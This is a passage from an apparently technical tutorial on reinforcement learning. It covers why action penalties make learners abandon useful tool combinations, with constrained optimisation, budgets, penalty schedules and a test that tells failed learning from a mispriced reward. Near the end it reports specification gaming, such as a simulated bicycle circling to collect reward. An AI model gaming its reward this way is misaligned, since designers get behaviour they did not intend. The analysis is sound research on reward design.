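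Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus leads their teams to maximize the score plus the bonus. Their proof requires the bonus to outweigh the curvature of the original score, so that the combined objective has a single peak. For the two switches, the same argument requires a β of 0.25, although 0.091 is enough. At that higher strength, each switch is on about 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus "a remedy rather than a universal fix" because it has to be so strong.

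Another objection is that the bonus applies to everything the learner does, including what it already does well. Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues argue in *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) that enough entropy to discover the next stage of a task also corrupts the stages already learned. Suppose a learner has mastered a choice between two actions, one worth 0.2 more than the other. With β = 0.1, the bonus that frees the two switches makes the learner pick the better action only 88% of the time. In a task with ten such choices, it gets all of them right in only 28% of attempts.

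Minelli and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The arm had to reach a peg, grasp it, lift it and insert it into a tight hole, with rewards for intermediate stages. Training usually stalled just before insertion. It sometimes stalled as early as grasping, because the arm was penalized for knocking over the peg and learned not to approach it. The network that estimated how promising each situation was lowered its estimate for the whole area around the peg, even though most of the movements leading there had been right. Eight years after the Mountain Car study, a newer algorithm still learned to avoid a necessary step because of a penalty.

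Their solution estimates a value for each action and compares the action taken with 32 sampled from the policy in the same situation. It also sets a minimum amount of random variation in the arm's movements. Across five runs, the method began to escape the plateau after about 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. PPO with the same minimum variation either stalled or needed far more training. The new method also failed without this minimum, because its variation could collapse until the sampled actions were identical, leaving nothing to compare.

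More accurate credit didn't help the factored learner in the two-switch problem because its average slope was already in the wrong direction. In the peg task, the main obstacle was that the advantages shrank to noise once every attempt earned the same partial reward, so comparing actions could supply the missing direction. This evidence comes from one simulated task, and a comparison can only help if its sample includes a useful action. If each switch is on 1% of the time, a sample of 32 settings has only about a 0.3% chance of including one with both switches on.

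### When charging for every action helps

Penalties don't always suppress exploration. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that penalizing a learner for each action can make finding a goal in unknown surroundings tractable. Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge needs at least exponential time in the worst case, or that it needs extra mechanisms to avoid this.

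Suppose a learner has to take ten correct steps in a row to reach a goal. At each step, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. A learner that chooses at random needs 2,046 actions on average to reach the goal. A Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero does no better if only the goal gives a reward, because its estimates stay at zero until it reaches the goal.

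Suppose each action carries a penalty of 1. After the learner tries an action, the action's estimated value falls below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. The untried actions now look better, so the learner moves on to them. Places look worse the more often it visits them, which keeps it from wandering around the same area indefinitely. Koenig and Simmons show that changing the initial estimates can have the same effect as adding the penalty. In both cases, the initial estimates are higher than the actual results.

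In this kind of task, every action incurs the penalty and the learner has to keep acting until it reaches the goal. In the two-switch problem, by contrast, leaving both switches off incurs no penalty. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each combination and starts them all at 0 could leave both switches off forever, because the result of 0 never falls below the initial estimate. If the estimates started at 1, every result would fall below its estimate, so the learner would try each of the four combinations once and then keep turning both switches on.

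## Fixed penalties, constraints and penalty schedules

The remedies in the previous section change how a learner explores, but a designer can also change how the cost enters training. Most of the examples so far used a fixed coefficient, which keeps λ the same throughout training. A limit on expected cost caps the learner's average cost, and training adjusts λ until the policy meets the limit. A hard budget caps the cost of every episode.

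The Lisbon agent had a fixed coefficient of 0.1 per call. A limit could instead restrict the agent to an average of two calls per question, which would allow four calls on one question if it made none on another. A hard budget of two calls per question would not allow this.

Cost limits appeal to designers who know the highest acceptable cost but not what penalty would keep the learner within it. Limits also seem to keep the learner from discarding options too early, since a learner that stays below its limit needs no penalty.

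### How a multiplier sets the price

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the expected task reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a limit d. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, but with a coefficient that moves:

L = E[task reward] − λ·(E[cost] − d)

The coefficient λ is now called a multiplier. Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
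2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η·(average cost − d)), where η is a small step size.
3. Update the policy with λ as the penalty coefficient, then return to step 1.

Suppose the limit is one switch per attempt, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.2. If the policy turns on 1.4 switches on average, λ rises to 0.24. If it turns on 0.6, λ falls to 0.16. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward the learner for turning on switches. A fixed coefficient is the same procedure with η = 0, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*.

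In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) change λ more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each value of λ. They prove that their method ends at a policy within the limit, provided that every local minimum of the cost is also within the limit. Their example of a policy within the limit is a robot that applies no torque to its joints. That robot stands still and earns nothing for walking, yet it meets the guarantee. Leaving both switches off would also meet it, because the guarantee doesn't require the policy to earn any reward.

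### Fixed coefficients on simulated robots

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed how sensitive a learner can be to the size of a fixed penalty coefficient. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs a cost outside a safe area that is narrower than the circle. With a coefficient of 1, the robot collected the reward but incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Their method, which recalculates the multiplier at every update to keep each new policy close to the cost limit, learned to run while roughly keeping to that limit.

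The experiment doesn't establish that the learner discarded options prematurely at a penalty of 5, although the result looks that way. With that penalty, every way of earning the reward might have incurred penalties larger than the reward itself, and then staying put would have been correct.

Tessler and colleagues' results for Half-Cheetah, the simulated runner from the previous section, come closer to settling the question. The researchers aimed to keep the runner's average torque below 25% of the maximum.

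| Penalty coefficient | Average torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 2,989.5 |
| 0.00001 | 40.8% | 2,462.3 |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 |
| 100 | 13.9% | −2.4 |
| Multiplier | 26.7% | 1,547.1 |

If the penalty counts torque as a fraction of its maximum, as the percentages suggest, then full torque on all six joints for the 1,000 steps of an episode would subtract 600 at a coefficient of 0.1. The policy trained without a penalty would then score at least 2,389 under the penalized objective, while the policy trained with the penalty scored less than zero. The learner gave up running even though running would have scored higher. At a coefficient of 100, the torque of the policy trained without a penalty would subtract about 227,000, far more than running earned, so giving up was right. The robots trained at the two coefficients ended with almost identical torque and reward, so this calculation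 is needed to tell that giving up was a mistake at 0.1 and correct at 100.

Tessler and colleagues suggest an explanation. Reward grows during training, whereas a fixed penalty has its full size from the start, so a learner facing a large penalty early on may respond only to the penalty and quickly settle in a local optimum. They did not test this explanation separately. Their results also show that a coefficient that works for one robot may not work for another. The coefficient that stopped Half-Cheetah from running nearly doubled the reward of a simulated humanoid, from 617 to 1,152.

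### The recent case for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed coefficient is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because the right coefficient may not exist. In their example, the goal is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. But if the learner minimizes cos x + λ·sin x, every λ below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every λ above 1 gives x = 0, which uses none of the allowance. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, and the correct x is still not a minimum. Ant-Circle shows a similar jump from ignoring the cost to avoiding it completely, although Achiam and colleagues tried no coefficient between 1 and 5.

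There is also a practical reason to prefer a constraint to a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. None came within a percentage point of 70%, and the closest gave an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked, but argue that a poor coefficient, unlike a poor step size, changes the problem being solved. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this task and under 2% in another.

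They don't extend the argument to every cost. If a quantity is a soft preference, or one aim among several, they consider a penalty more natural. A penalty suits someone who pays for each web search and would happily pay for more if the answers improved enough. Their paper therefore doesn't imply that designers should stop penalizing tool calls. It also leaves open whether a constraint would help a learner find complementary options, which depends on how the policy chooses.

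### A limit that independent choices cannot use well

In the two-switch example, the reward is 1 when both switches are on, and the limit is an average of one switch on per attempt. A joint policy can turn both on in half its attempts and neither on in the rest, which earns an average of 0.5. No policy within the limit can do better, because every success uses two switches. A factored policy, which turns the switches on independently with probabilities p and q, must keep p + q at or below 1. Its average reward, p·q, is then at most 0.25, reached at p = q = 0.5, because when one switch is on, the other is off half the time.

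The multiplier method gives no hint of this difference. For a given λ, it looks for the policy with the highest value of

p·q − λ(p + q − 1)

This is a straight line in p when q is fixed, so the highest value is always at a corner, where each switch is either always on or always off. Having both on gives 1 − λ, both off gives λ, and only one on gives 0. The best value is the larger of λ and 1 − λ. It is an upper bound on what any policy within the limit can earn, because the subtracted term is zero or negative for such a policy. The lowest of these bounds is 0.5, at λ = 0.5. The factored optimum is 0.25, and the difference between the two, also 0.25, is the duality gap.

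*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is no duality gap if the learner can use any policy, rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. The proof relies on the fact that, for any two policies, another policy exists whose reward and cost are both the average of theirs. In the switch example, averaging "both on" and "both off" gives a reward of 0.5 at a cost of 1, which a joint policy can achieve by choosing each half the time. A factored policy sets the switches independently, so averaging its probabilities to p = q = 0.5 gives the same cost but half the reward.

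The reason is a quadratic condition that every factored policy has to meet:

P(both on) × P(both off) = P(only A on) × P(only B on)

An even mixture of "both on" and "both off" violates the condition, because the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0. *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen, Zhou and Huang, proves that the zero-gap result does not hold for teams and traces the failure to a condition of this type. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) adds that the gap persists when the agents' policies have adjustable parameters, as neural networks do.

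Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss for a restricted class of policies. The bound is small if the class can closely approximate every possible policy, which a factored class can't do. They acknowledge that commonly used networks often can't either, since many output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of each action.

### Why no price holds the compromise in place

At p = q = 0.5, each slope is 0.5 − λ. Training raises both probabilities to 1 and breaks the limit if λ is below 0.5, and lowers both to 0 if λ is above 0.5. At exactly λ = 0.5 the slopes are zero, but the point is a saddle. Raising or lowering both probabilities by 0.1 improves the penalized score by 0.01, so even a slight disturbance leads the learner to move both to 1 or both to 0.

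A changing multiplier doesn't settle there either. The run below starts at p = q = 0.2 and λ = 0. Each step updates λ with η = 0.1, then adds half the slope to each probability.

| Step | p and q | λ | Average number of switches on | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.52 | 0.57 |
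| 18 | 0.12 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 0 | 1.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner finds the pair quickly because there is no penalty at first. It then exceeds the limit, and λ starts to rise. But when both switches are always on, turning one off loses the whole reward, so neither slope becomes negative until λ passes 1. That is twice the value of 0.5 at which the pair stops being worth having. Both probabilities then collapse, and λ takes another dozen steps to return to zero. The switches stay off even then, because both slopes are also zero when both switches are off. The learner now meets the limit, but it has discarded two options it had already learned to use together.

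The standard engineering remedy for this kind of overshoot is to add a second term to the multiplier, proportional to the current excess, so that the penalty responds immediately as well as through slow accumulation. Ramirez and colleagues needed this term for their cosine example, and they cite a 2026 theorem that a strong enough term makes a method of this kind settle if it starts close to a regular solution. For the switches, the term has to be larger than 0.5 times the excess. When it equals the excess, the run in the table settles at p = q = 0.5 instead of collapsing. This recovers the factored learner's best policy, but that policy still earns half as much as the joint policy.

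### A multiplier that keeps running

Joint policies avoid the gap, but training with a fixed penalty still can't single out the right one. At λ = 0.5, having both on scores the same as having both off, and so does every mixture of the two. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place that connects them. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each place solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards makes training produce that policy.

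Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier λ after training. The policy takes λ as an input along with the state and learns a good response to each value of λ. During use, λ rises and falls with the measured cost, and the behavior changes with it. They prove that the sequence of actions then meets the limits in the long run and comes within η·B²/2 of the best reward, where B is the largest possible distance between cost and limit in one step. The individual policies along the way don't have to be optimal.

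In the two-switch problem, the learner would keep both switches on while λ is below 0.5 and both off while it is above, so λ would hover around 0.5. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the average reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.45. Even a factored policy can achieve this, because both choices depend on λ and change together. The gap disappears because the two choices are no longer independent over time.

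But the proof assumes that the learner has found the best policy for each penalty. Paternain and colleagues similarly assume that ordinary reinforcement learning comes within a small δ of the highest penalized score. The factored learner meets neither assumption in the trap. At a penalty of 0.3, it scores 0 while the best policy scores 0.4, so δ is as large as the whole gain from the pair.

### When a limit does remove the trap

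Whether a limit helps depends on its size and the multiplier's starting value. Suppose the limit is two switches, exactly the number the pair needs, and λ starts at 0. The learner never exceeds the limit, so λ stays at 0 and training never lowers the probability of either switch. From p = q = 0.05, both probabilities reach 1 in eight steps of the usual size, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.3 would have reduced both to 0 in one step.

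A cautious designer might start λ high and let it fall, but the learner can then discard useful options before λ is low enough. With p = q = 0.2 and λ starting at 0.3, a step size of 0.1 lowers λ fast enough for both probabilities to recover, while with a step size of 0.01 both reach zero on the fourth step. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 on two simple tasks, the learner kept to the limit but could lose a substantial part of its reward.

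The generous limit also has to be roughly right. If there is a third switch that does nothing, a limit of two still allows the useful pair. When the useless switch pushes the average above two, λ rises and training turns that switch off. With a limit of three, λ stays at zero, so no penalty discourages the learner from using the useless switch. The designer therefore has to know roughly what the best combination uses before anyone has found it.

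### Hard budgets

A hard budget applies to every episode, while a limit on the average lets some episodes exceed it if others stay below. The table gives the highest reward in the two-switch problem for three ways of allowing "one switch".

| Rule | Joint policy | Factored policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most one on, on average | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| More than one on in at most 10% of attempts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
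| Never more than one on | 0 | 0 |

The last rule forbids the pair, so no training method could find it. A hard budget of two always allows the pair.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train with such budgets. The policy's input includes how much it has spent in the episode. It incurs no penalty until it exceeds the budget, when it is penalized for everything it has spent so far, and then for each further expense. With a budget of two calls and a coefficient of 0.1, the Lisbon agent's first two calls would subtract nothing from its reward, its third would subtract 0.3, and its fourth 0.1. Jiang, Mai and colleagues prove that an infinite coefficient gives a policy that never overspends, and that some finite coefficient is enough to keep average spending within the budget.

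Penalizing only attempts that exceed the budget protects complementary options that fit within it, because training doesn't discourage a search without code. It also leaves two useless calls unpenalized. Jiang and colleagues start their penalty coefficient high and cut it by 5% when recent episodes have all stayed within the budget. A high start is less dangerous here than with an ordinary penalty, since it only affects attempts that exceed the budget.

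Some budgets end the episode when they run out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show that this can change which option looks best even to an agent that calculates perfectly. Their example is an assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill, currently 10 points, with one answer left to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with a probability of 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed one gains 10 with a probability of 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so for the assistant the averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the detailed answer. When many steps remain, the agent can instead reject options with a higher average reward because they might end the episode, even though its learning hasn't failed.

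### Phasing the penalty in

A designer who uses a penalty instead of a limit can still choose when to introduce it. With a warm-up, the learner trains without the penalty for a while, and then the penalty applies in full. With a ramp, the penalty increases a little at each step. Every run in the table starts at p = q = 0.05 and uses the same step size as before. The final penalty is 0.3 per switch, except in runs that have a limit instead.

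| Schedule | Result | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty from the start | both off | 1 |
| Free for 4 steps, then full | both off | 9 |
| Free for 5 steps, then full | both on | 11 |
| Ramp from 0 to 0.3 over 10 steps | both off | 9 |
| Ramp from 0 to 0.3 over 15 steps | both on | 11 |
| Limit of two switches, λ from 0 | both on | 8 |

After four steps without a penalty, both probabilities are 0.25, and after five they are 0.38. The threshold is 0.3, so the fifth step decides the outcome. Under a ramp, the threshold rises with the penalty, and the probabilities have to stay above it. With the faster ramp, the threshold overtakes them at about 0.13.

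The right length for the penalty-free period is hard to guess in advance. Starting from p = q = 0.01, the learner in the table would need nine penalty-free steps, while one that adjusts logits needs thousands, as the previous section showed. A schedule tied to the success rate is safer than one tied to the number of steps. In this problem, if the pair succeeds in more than 9% of attempts, p + q is above 0.6, so the learner keeps both switches when the full penalty takes effect. For five switches with equal probabilities and a penalty of 0.1 each, the threshold is 5.6%.

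Researchers who train walking robots have used this idea for years. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) multiplied cost terms, such as joint torque and joint speed, by a factor that started below 1 and rose during training. The robot first learned to move as commanded and then to do so within its physical limits. Standing still avoids most of these costs, so applying them in full from the start would have favored it before the robot could walk.

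Once a warm-up ends, the learner is trained on the designer's full objective, including the penalty for a switch that does nothing. During the warm-up there is no penalty, so the learner has no reason to drop such a switch, which can make this period expensive with real tools.

### Charging only successful attempts

Another schedule depends on the result of each attempt instead of the date. The learner incurs the penalty only if the attempt succeeds, and a failed attempt scores zero whatever it used. For the two switches, the average score becomes

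J = p·q·(v − 2c)

and the slope in p is q(v − 2c). With v = 1 and c = 0.3, this is 0.4q, which is never negative. A lone use of A no longer counts against it, and both probabilities climb from 0.05 to 1 in 17 steps. If each switch cost 0.6, the slope would be −0.2q and the learner would correctly drop the pair.

The rule still removes useless options. Suppose the learner turns on a third switch, which does nothing, with probability s. The slope in s is −c·p·q, so training lowers s as soon as some attempts succeed. At first s falls slowly, because at p = q = 0.2 the slope is only −0.012, compared with −0.3 under an ordinary penalty.

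The disadvantage of the success-only rule is that it doesn't penalize waste in failed attempts. If the Lisbon agent can't answer a question, it gets the same score for ten searches as for none. The rule also overvalues unreliable combinations. Suppose the pair of switches works only half the time. Using it earns 0.5 on average and incurs a penalty of 0.6, so under the original objective the learner should leave both switches off. Under the success-only rule, the pair scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the learner adopts it even though it loses an average of 0.1 per attempt under the original objective.

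The total penalty must also stay below the reward. At 0.3 per call, a right answer that took four calls would score −0.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer with no calls.

Combining the two schedules can limit these problems. If training at first applies the penalty only to successful attempts, the probabilities in the table's starting position pass 0.3 after ten steps. Training can then apply the full penalty to every attempt without pushing the learner into the trap, so an unreliable pair or a pointless search in a failed attempt lowers the score again.

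## Telling a wrong reward from failed learning

When a learner drops a tool, the learner's designer can delay the penalty, apply it only to successful attempts, or replace it with a limit. These changes help only if dropping the tool was a mistake, and falling use alone doesn't show whether it was. There are three possible conclusions.

- Learning failed. Some combination that includes the option scores higher under the penalized objective than the learned policy does, but training didn't find it.
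- The penalty is mispriced. The learner correctly maximized the score it was given, but the penalty was higher than the resource's true cost, so the best-scoring policy isn't the one the designer wanted.
- The option isn't worth its true cost. The learner was right to drop it, even if the designer expected otherwise.

What the designer should do depends on why the learner dropped the option. If learning failed, the designer should change how the learner explores or when the penalty starts. If the penalty is too large, the designer has to reduce it, because a better learner would only drop the option more reliably. If the option isn't useful enough to justify a correctly set penalty, the designer doesn't need to change anything.

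### Forcing the full combination

The designer can separate the three verdicts by forcing the learner to use the full combination for a batch of attempts and comparing the results with those of the learned policy on the same tasks. The designer scores both sets of results twice, once with the penalty from training and once with the true cost.

The true cost is what the designer gives up for each use of a tool, on the same scale as the reward. Suppose a right answer to the Lisbon question is worth 50 cents to the agent's owner and a search costs 1 cent. The true cost of a search is then 0.02, so a penalty of 0.1 is five times too high. But the pair of tools still scores 0.8 under that penalty, so the excessive penalty wouldn't explain why the agent dropped them.

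The table shows the results of the test for the two switches, which earn 1 only when both are on. The learned policy leaves both off, so it scores 0 on both measures.

| Penalty per switch | True cost per switch | Penalized return of the pair | True value of the pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | learning failed |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | penalty mispriced |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | rightly dropped |
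| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | learning failed, and the penalty is too low |

The designer should compute both scores even when the first suggests failed learning, as it does in the last row. Better training there would make the learner adopt a pair that loses 0.2 on every attempt, so the designer should correct the cost penalty first.

Many designers skip the test and lower the penalty until the option comes back. This often works, but it doesn't show that the original penalty was wrong. Starting from p = q = 0.2, the factored learner drops the pair at a penalty of 0.3 and keeps it at 0.15, although the pair is worth using at either penalty. Lowering the penalty can also make the learner keep options it should drop. Suppose the correct penalty is 0.3 and a third switch adds 0.2 to the reward by itself. A learner trained at 0.15 keeps that switch, which loses 0.1 on every attempt under the correct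 penalty. Training at 0.15 until the pair is established and then returning to 0.3 would keep the pair and remove the third switch.

A precedent from general machine learning is the "Optimization Verification test" in Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), described for a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. If its landings are worse than a human pilot's, the engineer scores the pilot's flight with the reward function. If the pilot's flight scores higher than the helicopter's, the learning algorithm is at fault. Otherwise, the reward function is. The pilot's flight only has to be better than the algorithm's, not the best possible. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, include a check to make beforehand. If the learned controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault.

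Ng's test uses only one score because the pilot's landing is known to be better. When a learner discards a tool, the designer may not know whether the tool was worth using, and so also needs the comparison at true cost.

Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting how often each part is at fault. For tool use, testing each group of questions separately can reveal a failure that an average hides. Suppose an agent never uses its two tools. It answers 80% of questions correctly from memory and would need both tools for the rest, so it scores 0.8. Forcing it to use both tools on every question, with a penalty of 0.1 per call, makes every answer correct but also gives a score of 0.8. These equal averages hide the benefit of using the tools only on the hard questions, which would give a score of 0.96.

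Chance also affects the comparison. If the forced pair gives a right answer 70% of the time, its penalized return averages 0.5, and an estimate of that average from 25 attempts has a standard error of about 0.09. That is precise enough to distinguish the pair from a policy that scores 0, but not from one that scores 0.45.

### Knowing what to force

The test's main limit is that someone must know which combination to force. Twenty tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and a designer who could name the right set might not need the learner to find it. Forcing one tool at a time doesn't solve the problem, because turning on A alone gives −0.3, the same misleading result that made the learner drop it.

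Starting with everything on works better. Suppose twenty switches each carry a penalty of 0.3, and only A and B matter. The full set scores 1 − 6 = −5. Turning off a useless switch raises the score by 0.3, while turning off A or B lowers it by 0.7. A designer who goes through the switches once, leaving off each one whose removal helps, is left with A and B after twenty comparisons. Ng's slides recommend a similar procedure, called ablative analysis, for finding out which parts of a system matter. In their example, a spam filter's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 94% as an engineer removes its features in turn, and most of the loss comes from removing the email text parser. The procedure is less reliable for a language-model agent, because having many unneeded tools may confuse the agent.

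A designer can also get the combination by training a policy without the penalty, then scoring it with the penalty included, as in the earlier calculation for Half-Cheetah.

A higher score for the forced combination is strong evidence that learning failed, but a lower score is weaker evidence that the learner was right. A policy trained without a penalty may make ten calls where two would do, so at 0.1 per call even a right answer scores 0. A forced agent may also lack practice. Suppose the Lisbon agent has stopped running code and now writes it so badly that it answers correctly only 15% of the time when forced to use both tools. The pair then scores 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so dropping it looks correct, even though with practice the agent might be right 90% of the time and score 0.7.

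### The wolf that ran into a rock

A story about a computer game shows how easily people can mistake failed learning for a bad reward. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* recounts, from Chinese reports, how simulated wolves received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves had become worse at catching sheep and had learned to end the game by crashing into a rock. Many people online compared the wolf to exhausted young workers. Others questioned the reward, and ChinAI introduced the story as a case of a misspecified AI system.

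Under the published rewards, a wolf that crashes at once scores −1, while one that catches a sheep after 20 seconds scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the reward ranks these two outcomes correctly. But a wolf that chases for 20 seconds and catches nothing scores −2, which is worse than crashing. If every chase lasted 20 seconds, chasing would beat crashing only for a wolf that succeeded more than 10% of the time. An unskilled wolf could therefore improve its score by crashing before it had learned to hunt. The learners in Koenig and Simmons's goal-finding tasks could not escape their penalties this way.

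Sdust, one of the game's designers, said that the main problem was too few training iterations. With more training, the wolves learned to catch sheep. This supports the view that learning had failed, not that the reward was wrong, although the evidence is the designer's own account and not a controlled comparison. The wolves may have recovered because random variation in their movements produced enough successful chases, as can happen with a softmax policy.

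### Penalties for side effects

Designers also penalize learners for disturbing their surroundings, and a learner can avoid this penalty most easily by doing nothing. Early experiments with SafeLife, a set of game levels built on the cellular automaton Game of Life, tested many penalty sizes. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the results for three tasks.

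In the first task, agents had to remove some patterns without disturbing others. Small penalties had little effect on performance or side effects. Above a coefficient of about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to near zero because the agents had stopped pursuing the reward. No intermediate penalty worked well, because performance fell before side effects did.

The results in that intermediate range are evidence of failed learning. If one policy earns less task reward than another and causes at least as many side effects, it scores lower at every penalty. According to the report, agents in this range did worse at the task without becoming safer. An agent trained with a smaller penalty would therefore have scored higher than they did under their own objective. Designers who have already trained agents with several penalties can check for this with little extra computation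 by scoring every finished policy with every penalty.

It is less clear whether the reward was wrong or learning failed for agents that gave up completely. If a careful player could clear the patterns and disturb little else, its penalized score would show that these agents had missed a better policy. Otherwise, giving up might be right. Weights & Biases concludes that finding the right balance may not be enough and that training agents to be both safe and effective needs new techniques.

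The second task was to create patterns, which was harder. Agents could get a fairly high reward or few side effects, but not both. The researchers judged them by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. Every trained agent scored below zero, which is worse than an agent that takes no actions. Here the useful policy to force is inaction. If inaction also beats a trained agent under the objective used in training, learning failed. If it wins only under the formula above, the training penalty was too low for what the researchers wanted.

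In the third task, agents had to reach an exit through fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones. Walking near the green patterns usually disrupted them, while new random patterns soon covered any damage to the yellow ones. Larger penalties for damage reduced the side effects but did not teach the agents which patterns were fragile. The side effects remained substantial, and no penalty made the agents reliably choose the yellow region.

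### When a high score is the problem

Specification gaming is behavior that earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts the classic case of a simulated bicycle that had to learn to ride to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes a similar risk with a robot footballer, whose rewards for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

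The forcing test distinguishes specification gaming from failed learning. Forcing the bicycle to ride to its goal would lower its score, because circling collects more bonuses, so the bicycle is a case of specification gaming. Forcing the two switches on at a penalty of 0.3 raises the score, which indicates failed learning. A penalty of the wrong size is closer to specification gaming, since the learner scores well without doing what the designer intended.

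A penalty that is the right size in one setting can also be the wrong size in another. OpenAI gives the example of an agent trained on racing games where driving off the road carries a small penalty. The agent might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

Much of this trouble comes from designing rewards by trial and error. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, note that people who add rewards by hand must make sure those rewards lead to the expected behavior and not to other local optima. Language models now write rewards too, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that these rewards, which may include penalties for making no progress, are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus given at every step can make prolonging an attempt more rewarding than finishing it. A bonus given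 once for reaching a milestone avoids that problem, but it can still change which attempts score best.

### Extra rewards that leave every policy's rank unchanged

One form of extra reward does have a guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

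F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A designer might give states near the goal a higher potential, so that progress earns a reward immediately.

The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards over an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, their sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the attempt started but not on what the learner did.

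Shaping therefore shifts the expected return from a given start by the same constant for every policy, not just the best one, as Klassen's slides point out. The exact objective keeps the same slopes everywhere, so shaping cannot create or remove a local optimum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential is a poor guide to progress.

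In the bicycle example, suppose each move has a penalty of 1 and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. Moving forward and back again gives −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so repeating this forever yields more total reward than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential function, moving back also subtracts 3, and the total is −2, the same as without the bonus.

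In the Lisbon case, let the potential be 0.3 once the agent has the census figures and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The agent gains 0.3 when it searches but loses it when the attempt ends, so searching and then answering wrongly still scores −0.1. If the agent kept the 0.3, that attempt would score 0.2, and searching would earn a positive score even on questions the agent could not answer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that setting the potential to zero at the end removes the last extra reward. Progress rewards such as those in DARS can bring a learner back to an option it has discarded only if it keeps some of those rewards.

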